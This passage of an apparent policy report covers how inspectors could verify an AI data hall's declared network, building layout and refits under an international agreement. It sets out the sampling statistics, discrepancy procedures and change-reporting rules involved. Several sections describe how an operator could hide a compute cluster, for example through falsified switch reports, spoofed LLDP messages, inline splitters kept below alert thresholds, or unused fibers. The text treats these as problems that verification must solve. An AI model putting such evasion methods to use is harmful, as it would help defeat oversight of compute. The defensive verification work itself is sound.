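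A hidden cluster might not use the declared switches. With the same non-blocking design, 2,016 accelerators would need 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches of their own. Discovery software would never reach them, because it can only follow links from devices it knows about. Imbue had this problem by accident when its network manager initially failed to detect the 320 switches, even though they had power and cables. Counting ports can make it hard to combine hidden and declared accelerators in one large training job, but inspectors have to find a separate cluster by looking for its room, power and cooling.

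### False reports from the operator's switches

Even in a hall with no free ports, the software comparison depends on equipment the operator controls. NVIDIA's tool logs in to the switches with passwords from the operator and compares the switches with a plan the operator loads. If it can't reach a switch, it leaves that switch out of the check. These choices are sensible for a company looking for its own mistakes, but they offer little protection if the company wants to hide something.

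An operator could change a switch's software to leave one port out of its report. A hidden machine could use the name of a declared accelerator, since basic LLDP messages include no proof of who sent them. Or technicians could insert a device into a declared link. If the device passed the LLDP messages through unchanged and diverted only some of the other traffic, the switches at both ends would still list each other as neighbors.

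The switches at both ends of a link each report it, so a false entry from one should conflict with the true entry from the other. This would catch a careless change, or one by a rogue employee with access to a single switch, but it wouldn't stop an operator who can change the software on all 96 switches.

Inspectors should still ask for the discovered list. Software can produce it in minutes, and it commits the operator to 8,192 specific statements about which port connects to which. People can then test some of those statements without relying on the switches.

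### Tracing, unplugging and measuring cables

The most direct test is to follow a cable by hand from one port to the other. If each trace takes 15 minutes, tracing all 8,192 links would take one person about a year, while tracing 200 would take 50 hours. Inspectors should choose some of the 200 by walking up to a switch and picking an occupied port, because a sample drawn only from the declaration would never include an undeclared cable.

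Tracing cables is harder in an older hall. Mogul and Wilkes (2023), in *Physical Deployability Matters*, report that staff in Google's data centers seldom remove old cables, because they might pull out the wrong one or damage something nearby, so the company leaves enough space in the trays for several generations of cables. A rack of switches can hold 256 cables, and installers often use pre-made bundles, in which nobody can follow a single cable by eye. Mogul and Wilkes also warn that existing data are often incomplete or wrong. An inspector in such a hall would find many abandoned cables that look like undeclared ones, and the operator might not know where they go.

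Witnessed disconnection lets inspectors check where a cable leads without following its route. A technician unplugs one end while inspectors watch the port at the other, where the indicator light should go out. The switch's software may control that light, so a better test is to unplug both ends and shine a visible red laser into the fiber. If the red light comes out at the declared port, the fiber leads there. If it doesn't, the fiber may be broken or lead somewhere else.

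The main drawback of these tests is disruption. Unplugging an accelerator's only network link can stop a training run that involves thousands of other accelerators. Unplugging a link to the spine is less disruptive because traffic can take another route, but repeated handling can damage or dirty a connector. Imbue found that even one slightly unreliable connection could slow an entire training run. Inspectors would do better to run these tests before the hall opens, and later to join technicians who are already replacing cables.

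Optical time-domain reflectometry measures how long a fiber is from one end. An instrument sends a pulse of light into the unplugged fiber and times the reflections from connectors, breaks and the far end:

distance = c × time / 2n

Here c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 0.3 meters per nanosecond, and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.47. The division by two allows for the return trip. A reflection after 100 nanoseconds comes from 0.3 × 100 / (2 × 1.47), or about 10 meters away. The end of a declared 40-meter fiber should appear after 392 nanoseconds. If it appears after 590 nanoseconds, the fiber is about 60 meters long, and the inspector should ask where the extra 20 meters go.

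Each connector also usually produces a spike in the instrument's reading, so the number of spikes should match the number of patch panels on the declared route. A splitter, which diverts part of the light into another fiber, appears as a sudden loss. The switches' own measurements may not reveal it. NVIDIA's tool raises an alert when the light received is more than 3 decibels weaker than the light sent. A splitter that takes half the light causes a loss of 3 decibels, right at the threshold, and one that takes a tenth causes a loss of only about 0.5 decibels.

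A fiber of the correct length can still lead to the wrong place, since 40 meters might reach the declared switch or go through the wall to a hidden one. The pulse also can't pass through a working switch or any other device that receives the light and sends it out again. After a strong reflection, many instruments can't distinguish anything for the next meter or more, a serious drawback on short cables. The method doesn't work on copper, or on optical cables with permanently attached electronic ends. At five minutes per link, including cleaning the connectors, testing all 8,192 links would take about 680 hours, even if every link were a single fiber.

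A common type of 400-gigabit link uses eight fibers, but its connector often has room for twelve. If the cable contains all twelve, the middle four are normally dark. With adapters at both ends, an operator could send other data through those four while the declared link ran normally. Inspectors should also test the dark fibers, which should all end at the same place as the others.

The type of optical transceiver, the part that converts electrical signals to light, roughly limits how far a link can run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cheaper multimode parts reach about 50 meters, while single-mode parts reach between 500 meters and 2 kilometers and can cost 2.5 times as much. In the hypothetical hall, a cable from the switches in the middle to the farthest corner runs 45 meters along right-angled trays, plus a few meters for the drops into the racks. Most links could therefore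 use multimode parts. The operator might reasonably use single-mode parts everywhere, for example to buy only one type, but an isolated single-mode pair in a row of multimode links is worth testing.

Inspectors can combine these methods, using a red laser to confirm where a fiber ends and reflectometry to check whether anything interrupts it along the way. Neither method relies on data from the switches, but both test only the fibers that someone has found. The building checks have to find any cable that builders concealed in the structure.

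### Why taps depend on the surrounding topology

Network taps give a complete record only if no link bypasses them. To check this, inspectors can draw a boundary on the graph around a set of machines and list every link that crosses the boundary. Every link on the list needs a tap.

Cankaya suggests that inference clusters could have boundaries around pods of a few hundred accelerators. In the hypothetical hall, four leaf switches serve a pod of 256 accelerators and have 256 links to the spine. The pod could use any of these links to exchange data with the rest of the hall without using the frontend network, where the taps are. The operator would have to disconnect all 256 links, or inspectors would have to tap them too.

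Disconnecting them would be acceptable for models that run within one pod. For training, Cankaya concludes that the boundary has to enclose more machines, possibly a whole cluster, unless taps can keep up with the heavier traffic on the compute and storage fabrics. Such taps would be expensive, and delays would slow training. A larger boundary needs fewer taps per accelerator but contains more rooms, walls and cables to check.

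Limits on bandwidth depend on the same list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to everything else. They could still answer users' requests but couldn't efficiently take part in a larger training run. In the hypothetical hall, two leaf switches serve 128 accelerators and have 128 links to the spine. If each link carries 400 gigabits per second, as in Imbue's cluster, the operator has to remove 51,200 gigabits per second of capacity. If the agreed limit for the whole group were 10 gigabits per second, a single overlooked link could carry 40 times that amount.

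A link missing from the declaration is more serious than a wrong one inside the boundary. Two swapped cables within a pod may slow it down, but they don't open a path to the outside. Inspectors with limited time should therefore test every link on the boundary and only a sample of those inside.

### Optical circuit switches

The boundary is harder to define if the operator can change the topology without moving a cable. An optical circuit switch connects incoming fibers to outgoing ones, often with tiny movable mirrors. Unlike an ordinary switch, it doesn't read the data or convert the light to an electrical signal. A switch with 64 inputs and 64 outputs can pair them in 64 × 63 × … × 1 ways, or about 10⁸⁹.

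Google has used optical circuit switches instead of patch panels, where technicians have to move fibers by hand. Mogul and Wilkes explain that the switches make a network easier to expand and let Google frequently change the capacity between groups of machines as demand shifts. Google later used the switches to connect these groups directly and removed the expensive spine layer. Technicians still needed several hours per rack to move the fibers for that conversion, but afterward Google could make many changes through software.

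A declaration that lists one fixed set of links would soon be out of date in such a hall, even if the operator were honest. Discovery software wouldn't show the optical switch, because LLDP messages pass through it as light and the devices on each side list each other as direct neighbors. The operator could set the switch to the declared arrangement for an inspection and change it after the inspectors left. If one spare port led to a hidden cluster, the operator could connect that cluster to almost any declared group for a few hours at night.

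Inspectors could ask for a log of every change, but the log would come from the operator's control software, so it would have the same problem as the discovery reports. They could check the log against occasional measurements with their own instruments. Reflectometry can measure through the mirrors if the fibers on different routes have different lengths, but each measurement covers only the arrangement at that moment.

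It would be safer to declare only what stays fixed, which is where each fiber ends on the optical switch, and to assume that the switch can connect any of those fibers to any other. The inspectors' graph would then include every possible link. Four groups of 1,024 accelerators that share a set of optical switches would count as one group of 4,096, and the taps would have to go around the whole group. Staff would cap the unused ports, and inspectors would test every fiber that leads to an optical switch, because each one could reach the whole group.

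This would add little burden in a hall that trains one large model, because the boundary would probably enclose all 4,096 accelerators anyway. It would be a burden for an operator who wanted small, separate inference pods, who would have to keep optical circuit switches out of the pods' networks or let inspectors install a tap on every fiber between a pod and the switch.

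## How much to inspect and how to treat discrepancies

Tracing every network link in the hypothetical hall by hand would take one person about a year, so inspectors will check only some of the hall's features. They need to know how likely a partial check is to find a fault, and they need a plan for the faults they find, most of which will be innocent.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose inspectors divide the hall's walls, floor and ceiling into 4,680 cells of one square meter each and examine some of them at random. A cell is faulty if it contains something that the declaration omits, such as an unlisted opening. If a share p of the cells is faulty, a randomly chosen cell is sound with probability 1 − p. All n cells in a sample are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

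1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the cells are faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty cell, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. This formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same cell twice, which they wouldn't do, so it overstates the sample needed, especially when the sample is a large share of the hall. If only three cells in the hall are faulty, the formula calls for inspecting 4,672 cells, or nearly the whole hall, which is far more than necessary.

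In its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) gives a formula that avoids this problem. Let N be the total number of cells and d the number of faulty ones. A sample of n cells leaves out any particular faulty cell with probability 1 − n/N, and it leaves out all d of them with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that inspectors are willing to accept, and solving for n gives

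n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors round the answer up. For a 95 percent chance of detection, β is 0.05. The formula is a close approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the exact answer is the same or at most three items smaller in every case that matters for nuclear inspections.

| Faulty cells, of 4,680 | Cells to examine for a 95% chance | Share of the hall | Time with radar |
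|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (1 percent) | about 290 | 6% | 6 hours |
| 10 | 1,212 | 26% | 27 hours |
| 3 | 2,956 | 63% | 66 hours |
| 1 | 4,446 | 95% | 99 hours |

The times assume about 80 seconds per square meter, the pace of the radar scans described earlier, and that inspectors can reach every cell.

Sampling therefore suits common or large faults. The false wall in front of the hidden cluster would cover 180 cells, so measuring the wall's position at 78 random cells would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. But the cluster's fiber needs an opening in only one cell, and inspectors would have to examine 95 percent of the hall to have a 95 percent chance of finding that opening. Checking the remaining 234 cells would take five more hours, so they may as well inspect the whole hall.

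Nuclear inspectors usually have an easier version of this problem. The IAEA calculates d, the number of items a thief would have to empty, by dividing the amount of material it wants to protect by the average amount in each item. If the amount is 8 kilograms and each container holds half a kilogram, a thief has to empty 16 containers, and inspectors need to find only one of them. In a data hall, d may be 1, because a single fiber could be enough for an operator to get data past the network taps.

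Inspectors could also accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance, and inspectors would need to check 936 cells for a 20 percent chance of finding one opening. Cankaya uses a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to explain why modest odds might be enough. In the model, a "covert adversary" wants to cheat without getting caught, and is deterred if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. If inspectors came back ten times and drew a new 20 percent sample each time, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding an opening that stayed in place throughout.

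This argument is weaker for buildings than for the computing records that Cankaya mainly has in mind. A cheater who runs forbidden work every day has to avoid detection each time, but an operator has to drill a hole only once, and a hidden cluster might finish a training run before the third or fourth visit.

### Sampling places as well as lists

A larger sample won't help inspectors find undeclared penetrations if they draw it only from the declaration. If they check all 200 penetrations declared for a hall and find each one as described, they have confirmed the list, but this check had no chance of finding a 201st that was left off it.

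Financial auditors have the same difficulty with debts that a company leaves out of its accounts. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the US regulator PCAOB, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. They should instead sample a source that would include the omissions, such as payments the company made after the accounts closed. For a data hall, that source is the building itself, because a randomly chosen square meter of wall can contain an undeclared opening.

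Inspectors need a sample of listed items to test whether the list is correct, and a sample of the hall's surfaces to test whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA also checks declarations for correctness and completeness separately. A surface sample of 290 cells would include only about 12 of the 200 declared openings, so it would be a poor test of the list's accuracy.

| To find undeclared | Sample from |
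|---|---|
| Penetrations | Cells of wall, floor and ceiling |
| Circuits | Every breaker position, including blank ones |
| Network links | Switch ports and sections of cable tray |
| Cooling circuits | Lengths of pipe, valves and capped branches |
| Rooms | Straight lines from one outside wall to the other |

The set of places that inspectors sample from must also be complete. If they drew their grid on the operator's floor plan, a hidden room would have no cells, so no sample could include it. They should build the grid from their own scans, starting from the outside walls, and include the surfaces that the scanner couldn't reach.

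Some of the chosen cells will be behind a rack or a live power panel. PCAOB tells auditors who can't examine an item to consider whether their conclusion would change if that item were wrong. In a search for a single opening, finding one in the hidden cell would always change the conclusion, so inspectors have to find another way to see the cell, perhaps from the far side of the wall, or ask the operator to move the equipment. If they chose an easier cell instead, an operator could hide an opening by putting a rack in front of it.

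The operator must not be able to predict which cells will be inspected, but may suspect that inspectors are choosing cells with a good view of something secret. Both sides can avoid these problems by choosing the sample together. Each writes down a secret random number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them, and a program uses the sum to select the cells. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

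### Ranking features by what they would allow

The sample-size formula treats every item as equally important. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this assumption is generally false even for nuclear containers, because they hold different amounts of material. Items in a data hall differ much more in importance. For example, an unlisted opening might lead to the street or only to a closet.

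The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, for example because a single error could be too large to tolerate. Auditors then divide the remaining items into similar groups and sample each group. IAEA inspectors varied how thoroughly they checked items at Rokkasho in much the same way. In a data hall, how thoroughly inspectors check for an undeclared feature should depend on what that feature would let the operator do.

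| Feature | What an undeclared one would allow | Amount to check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or link across the monitored boundary | Data could bypass the taps | All |
| Large breaker, transformer or feeder | Power for a hidden cluster | All |
| Main cooling pipe or capped branch | Cooling for a hidden cluster | All |
| Opening between two monitored rooms | Little without another opening to the outside | Random sample, 90% chance |
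| Link inside a pod | A different arrangement of declared machines | Random sample, 50% chance |
| Rack a few centimeters out of place | Nothing by itself | Small random sample |

Data-hall inspectors should rank openings by what is on the other side of the wall and ignore size, because a fiber fits through almost any opening. Fire engineers at nuclear plants also have to rank penetrations, but they consider size as well as the equipment and fuel on each side of the wall, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fire Barrier Penetration Seals in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999).

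Ranking can save a lot of work. Suppose the hypothetical hall's two long walls, which have 720 cells, face the outside and another tenant, while its other surfaces adjoin monitored rooms. Inspectors could examine all 720 cells and sample 815 of the remaining 3,960, which would give them a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of ten faults there. They would inspect 1,535 cells in total, about a third of the hall.

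However, the operator can also use a published ranking to see where inspectors look least. An opening in a sampled surface leads only to another monitored room, so data would still have to cross the outer boundary, where inspectors check everything. This protection fails if a room believed to be monitored is not. Inspectors should therefore check the ranking on site and sample from every group.

### When instruments miss things

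So far the calculations have assumed that inspectors recognize a fault whenever they examine the right cell. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a faulty item from the chance of identifying it as faulty, and the chance of detection depends on both. If q is the chance of identification, the formula becomes

n = (N / q) × (1 − β^(1/d))

If examining a faulty cell reveals the fault 80 percent of the time (q = 0.8), inspectors need to examine about 360 cells instead of 290 when 1 percent of cells are faulty, and 3,695 instead of 2,956 when three cells are. For a single opening, the formula gives 5,558 cells, which is more than the hall has, because examining every cell once gives only an 80 percent chance of finding it.

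Examining every cell twice would raise that to 96 percent if the two misses were independent, but they often aren't. If radar misses a plastic conduit because it is too deep, a second radar scan will miss it too. Using a different method the second time helps more, even if that method is no better on average. The IAEA uses "nested" plans that spread a sample over two or three methods and keep the number of the most precise measurements low. In a data hall, inspectors might scan every surface with a laser, use radar on the high-ranked walls, and drill a few dozen holes for a borescope.

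Someone has to measure q using tests that resemble the real work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes ultrasonic checks in March 2012 that missed at least five flaws in a steam generator. The workers had trained on a mockup that differed from the real equipment. A data-hall inspectorate should test its staff on ordinary walls with real insulation, cables and steel bars, without telling them whether there are any openings or where they are.

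### How often honest declarations are wrong

No published figure appears to give the share of penetrations in ordinary buildings that differ from the drawings. The nearest substitute is data on the fire seals around cables and pipes in American nuclear plants. According to the NRC, a reactor unit has about 3,000 of these seals on average and can have up to 10,000. After the NRC warned of possible problems in 1988, at least 45 plants inspected every seal. Most of these plants found deficiencies, which ranged from negligible to widespread, and many dated from construction.

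From 1987 to September 1998, plants reported 58 cases of missing or breached seals, 63 of badly installed ones, 19 of inadequate documents and 17 of damage. These counts can't give an error rate, partly because some plants did not consider such defects reportable. But the reports do show how discrepancies arise innocently when workers open a seal or make a new hole to run a cable, fail to close it properly, and nobody notices until the next inspection. Data halls are less regulated and change their cables more often, so they would probably do no better.

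The chemical weapons treaty provides discrepancy rates, though for trade declarations rather than building layouts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares what importing and exporting countries declare about their trade in certain chemicals. A transfer discrepancy arises when the two countries' totals for a chemical don't match (Stimson Center, *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*). OPCW (2025) reports discrepancies in 567 (70 percent) of the 807 transfers large enough to require declaration, involving 89 countries.

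Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited 200 industrial sites in 2024. They recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 inspections (54 percent), and 11 inspections (5.5 percent) raised issues that needed further attention. At three sites, they found that the declaration was wrong and the site was not subject to inspection. None of the inspections produced what the OPCW records as an "uncertainty". A regime can evidently keep working when most of its declarations need some correction.

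### What a discrepancy is worth as evidence

Because innocent discrepancies are so common, finding one may say very little about whether a hall hides anything. Bayes' rule shows how little:

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / [ P(D given H) × P(H) + P(D given not H) × P(not H) ]

H means that the hall hides something, and D means that inspectors find a particular kind of discrepancy. Suppose that P(H), the chance of H before the inspection, is 1 percent, and that a dishonest hall has a 95 percent chance of showing each kind of discrepancy below. The first two rates for honest halls are borrowed from the OPCW's inspections, and the third is a guess.

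| Discrepancy | Honest halls that show it | Chance that the hall hides something |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete entry | 54% | 1.7% |
| Issue that needs further attention | 5.5% | 15% |
| Live fiber into an undeclared room | 0.1% | 91% |

An incomplete entry barely changes the odds that a declaration is dishonest. Several findings together can be much stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose inspectors in the 15 percent case also found unexplained power use of a kind that is 20 times as common in halls with dishonest declarations. The chance of dishonesty would rise to 78 percent. If one careless electrician could have caused both findings, the second would add much less.

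The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If a government already put the chance of cheating at 20 percent, the same finding would raise its estimate to 81 percent, compared with only 15 percent for a more trusting government. Rival states could honestly disagree about what the same hole in a wall means, so they should agree in advance how to respond to one.

Instruments also produce false alarms. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests to give false alarms about 1 percent of the time. At that rate, a full survey of the hall would flag 47 sound cells. If the hall had one real opening and the instrument identified 80 percent of openings, only about one flag in 60 would mark a real opening. Rechecking all 47 cells at 15 minutes each would take about 12 hours, which is tedious but feasible.

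How much harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction in auditing. If a sample wrongly suggests an error, further work normally corrects the mistake and the audit is only less efficient, but the audit has failed if a sample wrongly suggests there is no error. Inspectors should accept many false alarms if each leads to a second measurement, and very few if each leads to an accusation.

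### From query to referral

Cankaya describes the difficulty as an attribution problem, because a technical mismatch could come from cheating or malfunction. Deterrence weakens if an operator can dismiss every anomaly as an equipment fault, but the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that reliably end in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify those steps and asks readers for suggestions.

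The IAEA distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records or between the records and what inspectors see. An anomaly is a finding that might result from diversion or misuse, or that might prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. The agency's examples of possible anomalies include a significant unreported design change and a refusal of access. This distinction and the options that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings are enough to sketch a procedure. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared sleeve in the north wall with one fiber cable in it.

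1. Inspectors and the operator's staff measure and photograph the sleeve together, then seal it or put a camera on it. They do this before asking for an explanation, because a technician could pull the cable out in minutes. Until they know more, they treat it as a working link to the outside. In a case published by the NRC, a nuclear plant similarly treated questionable fire barriers as nonfunctional while its staff evaluated them.
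2. Inspectors send a written query. The operator has a fixed time, perhaps five working days, to explain the sleeve and supply evidence from before the inspection, such as a work order. The IAEA sends the state a letter after each design check, which can include a request for clarification or correction.
3. If the explanation fits what inspectors can see, the operator corrects the declaration, removes the cable and fills the sleeve. Inspectors confirm the work and keep the original entry on file.
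4. If the two sides disagree about the facts, they measure again together, preferably with a different instrument, and trace the fiber to its far end. Inspectors also draw an extra sample of similar openings, as the IAEA can do when its original sample turns up a defect.
5. If doubts remain, inspectors begin what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation. They might open the wall, search the rooms on both sides and repeat the energy balance. This costs the operator time and money, which is also a reason to keep accurate records.
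6. An unresolved case goes to a standing commission of experts from both sides, and then to their governments. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends such commissions for dealing with ambiguities promptly.

Each step needs a deadline, and a refusal should move the case to the next step automatically. Otherwise an operator could answer every query with a request for more time.

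Layout discrepancies can be easier to investigate than the failed hashes that Cankaya discusses. A failed hash may leave nothing further to examine, but inspectors can usually find out where a sleeve leads. Proving why someone put it there is much harder. The reason still matters because, as PCAOB notes, discovering fraud ordinarily has broader implications than discovering an error. If the work order for the sleeve turned out to be forged, inspectors would have to recheck everything they had accepted on the strength of the operator's records. If the sleeve was an honest mistake, they could recheck only the same contractor's other work.

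Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. This would be very expensive, and it would stop only the machines that inspectors know about. But once the declared racks were off, a hidden cluster that kept running would be much easier to see at the incoming power meter.

### How much to tolerate

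The OPCW's figures are a strong argument for tolerating small mismatches. If inspectors referred every mismatch to governments, a few halls could keep a commission busy for years, and hundreds of mislabeled cables might delay its review of a real violation. Operators who expected punishment for small errors would also be tempted to conceal them. Inspectors could abuse a strict rule by raising repeated queries to see more of a rival's equipment.

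The IAEA tolerates small differences. When it lists nuclear shipments that it can't match with receipts, it leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 16 grams. A cheater would have to exploit that allowance about 500 times to collect roughly enough for one weapon. A tolerance is fairly safe when each exception is harmless and a cheater would need a great many of them.

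The same is true of wall positions, provided that inspectors add up the differences. In nuclear safeguards, "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) means stealing an amount small enough to pass for measurement error. The IAEA looks for it by tracking the running total of MUF and its trend. Similarly, ten rooms in a row that each measure 4 centimeters short would all pass a tolerance of 5 centimeters, but their combined length would be 40 centimeters short. If each measurement had an independent standard error of 2 centimeters, the standard error of the total would be only 6.3 centimeters, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

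Even one undeclared fiber across the monitored boundary may matter on its own, so inspectors should have no tolerance for undeclared features of this kind. They don't have to accuse the operator over each one, but they should never close a case without finding out where the fiber goes.

Tolerance can also give an operator a reason to be untidy. In a hall where electricians have left 50 unlisted holes, one more attracts little attention, and the operator can offer the same excuse for all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. For data halls, a milder version would make the operator pay for a full survey if discrepancies exceeded an agreed limit. The limit should be a rate rather than a count, since a hall with 8,192 links will have more mistakes than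 one with 800.

Such a rule would be hard on operators of old halls, who may have inherited bad records from previous owners. A grace period at the start of an agreement, in which operators could correct any entry without penalty, would solve much of that problem. It would also make later discrepancies stronger evidence of concealment. If the share of honest halls with an unlisted opening fell from 54 percent to 5.5 percent, the chance that a hall with such an opening was hiding something would rise from 1.7 percent to 15 percent.

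## Keeping the declaration true through refits

Even a fully corrected declaration starts to go out of date the first time a technician replaces a cable. Operators therefore need rules for reporting changes, and inspectors need to know which earlier checks a change invalidates.

### What changes and how often

Cables and optical parts change most often, but published failure rates differ widely. Alibaba's figure implies two or three failures a month among the 4,096 accelerator links in the hypothetical hall. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites Alibaba's monthly rate of serious faults in the switches nearest the servers, 0.051 percent, which implies about one fault every two and a half years among 64 leaf switches. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, cites a much higher failure rate for links. It estimates that if each link lasts five years on average, a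 cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first job failure in under half an hour. At that rate the hypothetical hall would lose a link every 11 hours, or 68 a month. *UB-Mesh* (2025), which describes a network design from Huawei, estimates one network failure every 13.8 hours in a conventional cluster of about 8,000 accelerators, which suggests about 26 a month in a hall half that size.

Not every failure leads to a repair. In the networks that OpenAI uses for training, software steers data around bad links, so operators give low priority to most repairs of links between switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that technicians who repair a link often disturb neighboring links, which then drop out briefly. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that network cards and optics account for 15.8 percent of Alibaba's training failures, so a change log would also have to cover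 many repairs inside the servers.

Operators replace whole racks less often, and they disagree about how long the machines last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years in 2025, according to Hudson Labs' review of its filings. The National Law Review reports that NVIDIA defends estimates of four to six years, while the investor Michael Burry believes two to three is more realistic. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) also thinks the real lives are much shorter than company accounts assume.

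These accounting estimates give only a rough idea of the pace of replacement, because an operator may keep a rack for longer or move it to less demanding work. The operator of the hypothetical hall would replace about 13 of its 64 racks in an average year if racks last five years, and about 26 if they last two and a half. The operator would probably replace a row or more at once. New racks may also need more power and cooling, which can mean changing circuits and pipes too.

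According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, conventional large data centers take one or two years to grow to capacity, while xAI's Colossus took four months. The IAEA's model rules call for as-built design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives, which is longer than Colossus took to reach capacity.

Nuclear plants usually change much more slowly than data halls. The Tokai reprocessing plant was still operating 32 years after it opened, when Johnson and Ehinger wrote about it. A data hall on a five-year cycle would have replaced its machines six times in that time. States with an Additional Protocol update their descriptions of nuclear sites once a year, and the IAEA accepts reports of "no change", but the operator of a busy data hall could hardly ever report that even for a month.

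### Advance notice or a log

The IAEA's rules sort changes to a plant by their effect on safeguards. A state must report a significant change as soon as it decides to make the change, because inspectors may need to move a camera or install equipment before the work starts. It sends as-built information after the work. It can report minor changes with its next routine report on nuclear material. Each plant has its own document listing the changes that need advance notice.

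The European Union has its own nuclear inspectors and firmer deadlines. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators to declare changes to a plant's purpose, type or layout, particularly changes to access routes, as soon as they decide on them and at least 20 days before work starts. Operators have until 30 days after completion to declare most other changes.

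A data-hall agreement could borrow the 20 days for some changes, but not for network repairs. *UB-Mesh* assumes that such a repair takes 75 minutes on average, and no operator would wait three weeks to start one. The 20 days could sensibly apply only to changes that inspectors couldn't easily check once the work was finished. Work inside a wall that will be closed would qualify, but replacing a cable wouldn't, because inspectors can test the new cable at any time.

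| Change | When the operator reports it |
|---|---|
| Moved wall or new penetration | 20 days before work starts |
| New link across the monitored boundary | 20 days before |
| New transformer, feeder, generator or main cooling pipe | 20 days before |
| New row or new type of rack | 20 days before |
| Work that blocks a camera or breaks a seal | 20 days before |
| Identical replacement for a cable, transceiver or server tray | Logged the same day, reported monthly |
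| Urgent repair to anything that normally needs notice | By phone at once, with an inspection afterward |

Replacing a part on the monitored boundary with an identical one should also go in the phone category, because a technician has to unplug the tap or the cable beside it.

Optical circuit switches need a separate rule. *OMRC* (2026) describes software that rearranges optical circuits when a link fails. In one test, the failure lasted only 40 seconds, which is too short for anyone to send a notice. If the declaration already covers every connection the optical switch can make, the operator needs to give notice only before moving a fiber.

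A dishonest operator might split a large change into many small repairs that need no notice. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the repair log with the hall's usual failure rate. If Alibaba's rate applied, the hypothetical hall would average 2.3 failed accelerator links a month, and chance alone would produce eight or more in a month only about once in 30 years. But the estimates above range from 2 to 68 a month, so inspectors would have to learn each hall's rate from its own history. They could also ask staff to keep every failed part, with its serial number, until the next visit.

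Operators would need good internal records to meet any of these deadlines. The NRC has its inspectors check that licensees have a configuration management system for evaluating, making and tracking changes to a facility. A data-center company's ticketing system could do much of the same job if technicians had to update the declaration before closing a ticket.

### One refit, step by step

Suppose the operator wants to replace a row of 16 racks in the hypothetical hall. The old racks draw 130 kilowatts each and the new ones draw 200, an illustrative figure. On a 415-volt supply, each new rack needs about 278 amperes, so electricians have to replace any 250-ampere breakers. The row needs another 1.12 megawatts and about 27 more liters of cooling water per second.

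1. The operator sends a notice at least 20 days ahead. It gives the dates, the contractors, the row, the 32 rack feeds and the cable records that will change, and where the old racks will go.
2. The operator attaches draft versions of the affected drawings. Inspectors repeat the desk examination for these entries and for anything connected to them. Here they would ask whether the switchboard can carry the extra load.
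3. Inspectors decide which checks to repeat and when they need to be present. They have to answer quickly. The Euratom regulation gives inspectors up to six months for their initial observations on a declaration, but a data-hall inspectorate would need a limit of perhaps ten days.
4. Inspectors visit while the row is empty, scan the floor and the walls behind it, and test the new circuits with load banks. After the new racks arrive, they count the trays and check a sample of the cables.
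5. The operator submits as-built drawings. Once both sides have resolved the discrepancies, they sign a new version of the declaration.

In step 4, the inspectors should check the extra capacity by measuring the new racks under load. If the operator declared 200-kilowatt racks but installed ones that drew 130, the upgrade would leave enough spare power for nine hidden racks of 120 kilowatts each.

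The new version also has to show what it replaced. The hash tree for the drawings already gives each version a root, and the two sides can chain the versions together:

new version code = hash(previous version code, new root, change notice, date)

If the operator later altered version 3, its code would change, and so would the code of every later version. The inspectors would notice because they keep the original codes. They can also keep a hash of each entry without learning its contents. 10,000 hashes of 32 bytes each take up 320 kilobytes. The operator must keep the old random numbers for unchanged entries, or their hashes would change too. After the refit, inspectors compare the old and new hashes to see which entries changed. If the notice covered one row and an entry for the north wall has also changed, the operator has to explain it.

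### Which earlier evidence stays valid

Repeating the whole first inspection after every refit would be wasteful. Inspectors can reuse a piece of evidence from it if nobody could, during the refit, have altered what the evidence describes, or if a seal or camera would have recorded the attempt.

| Work | Checks to repeat | Evidence that normally stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a wall | Scans, radar images and penetration list for that wall | Outside dimensions, other walls, distant circuits |
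| Replacing a row of racks | Rack positions, feed tests, cable list and power readings for the row | Wall positions, other rows, main feeders that nobody touched |
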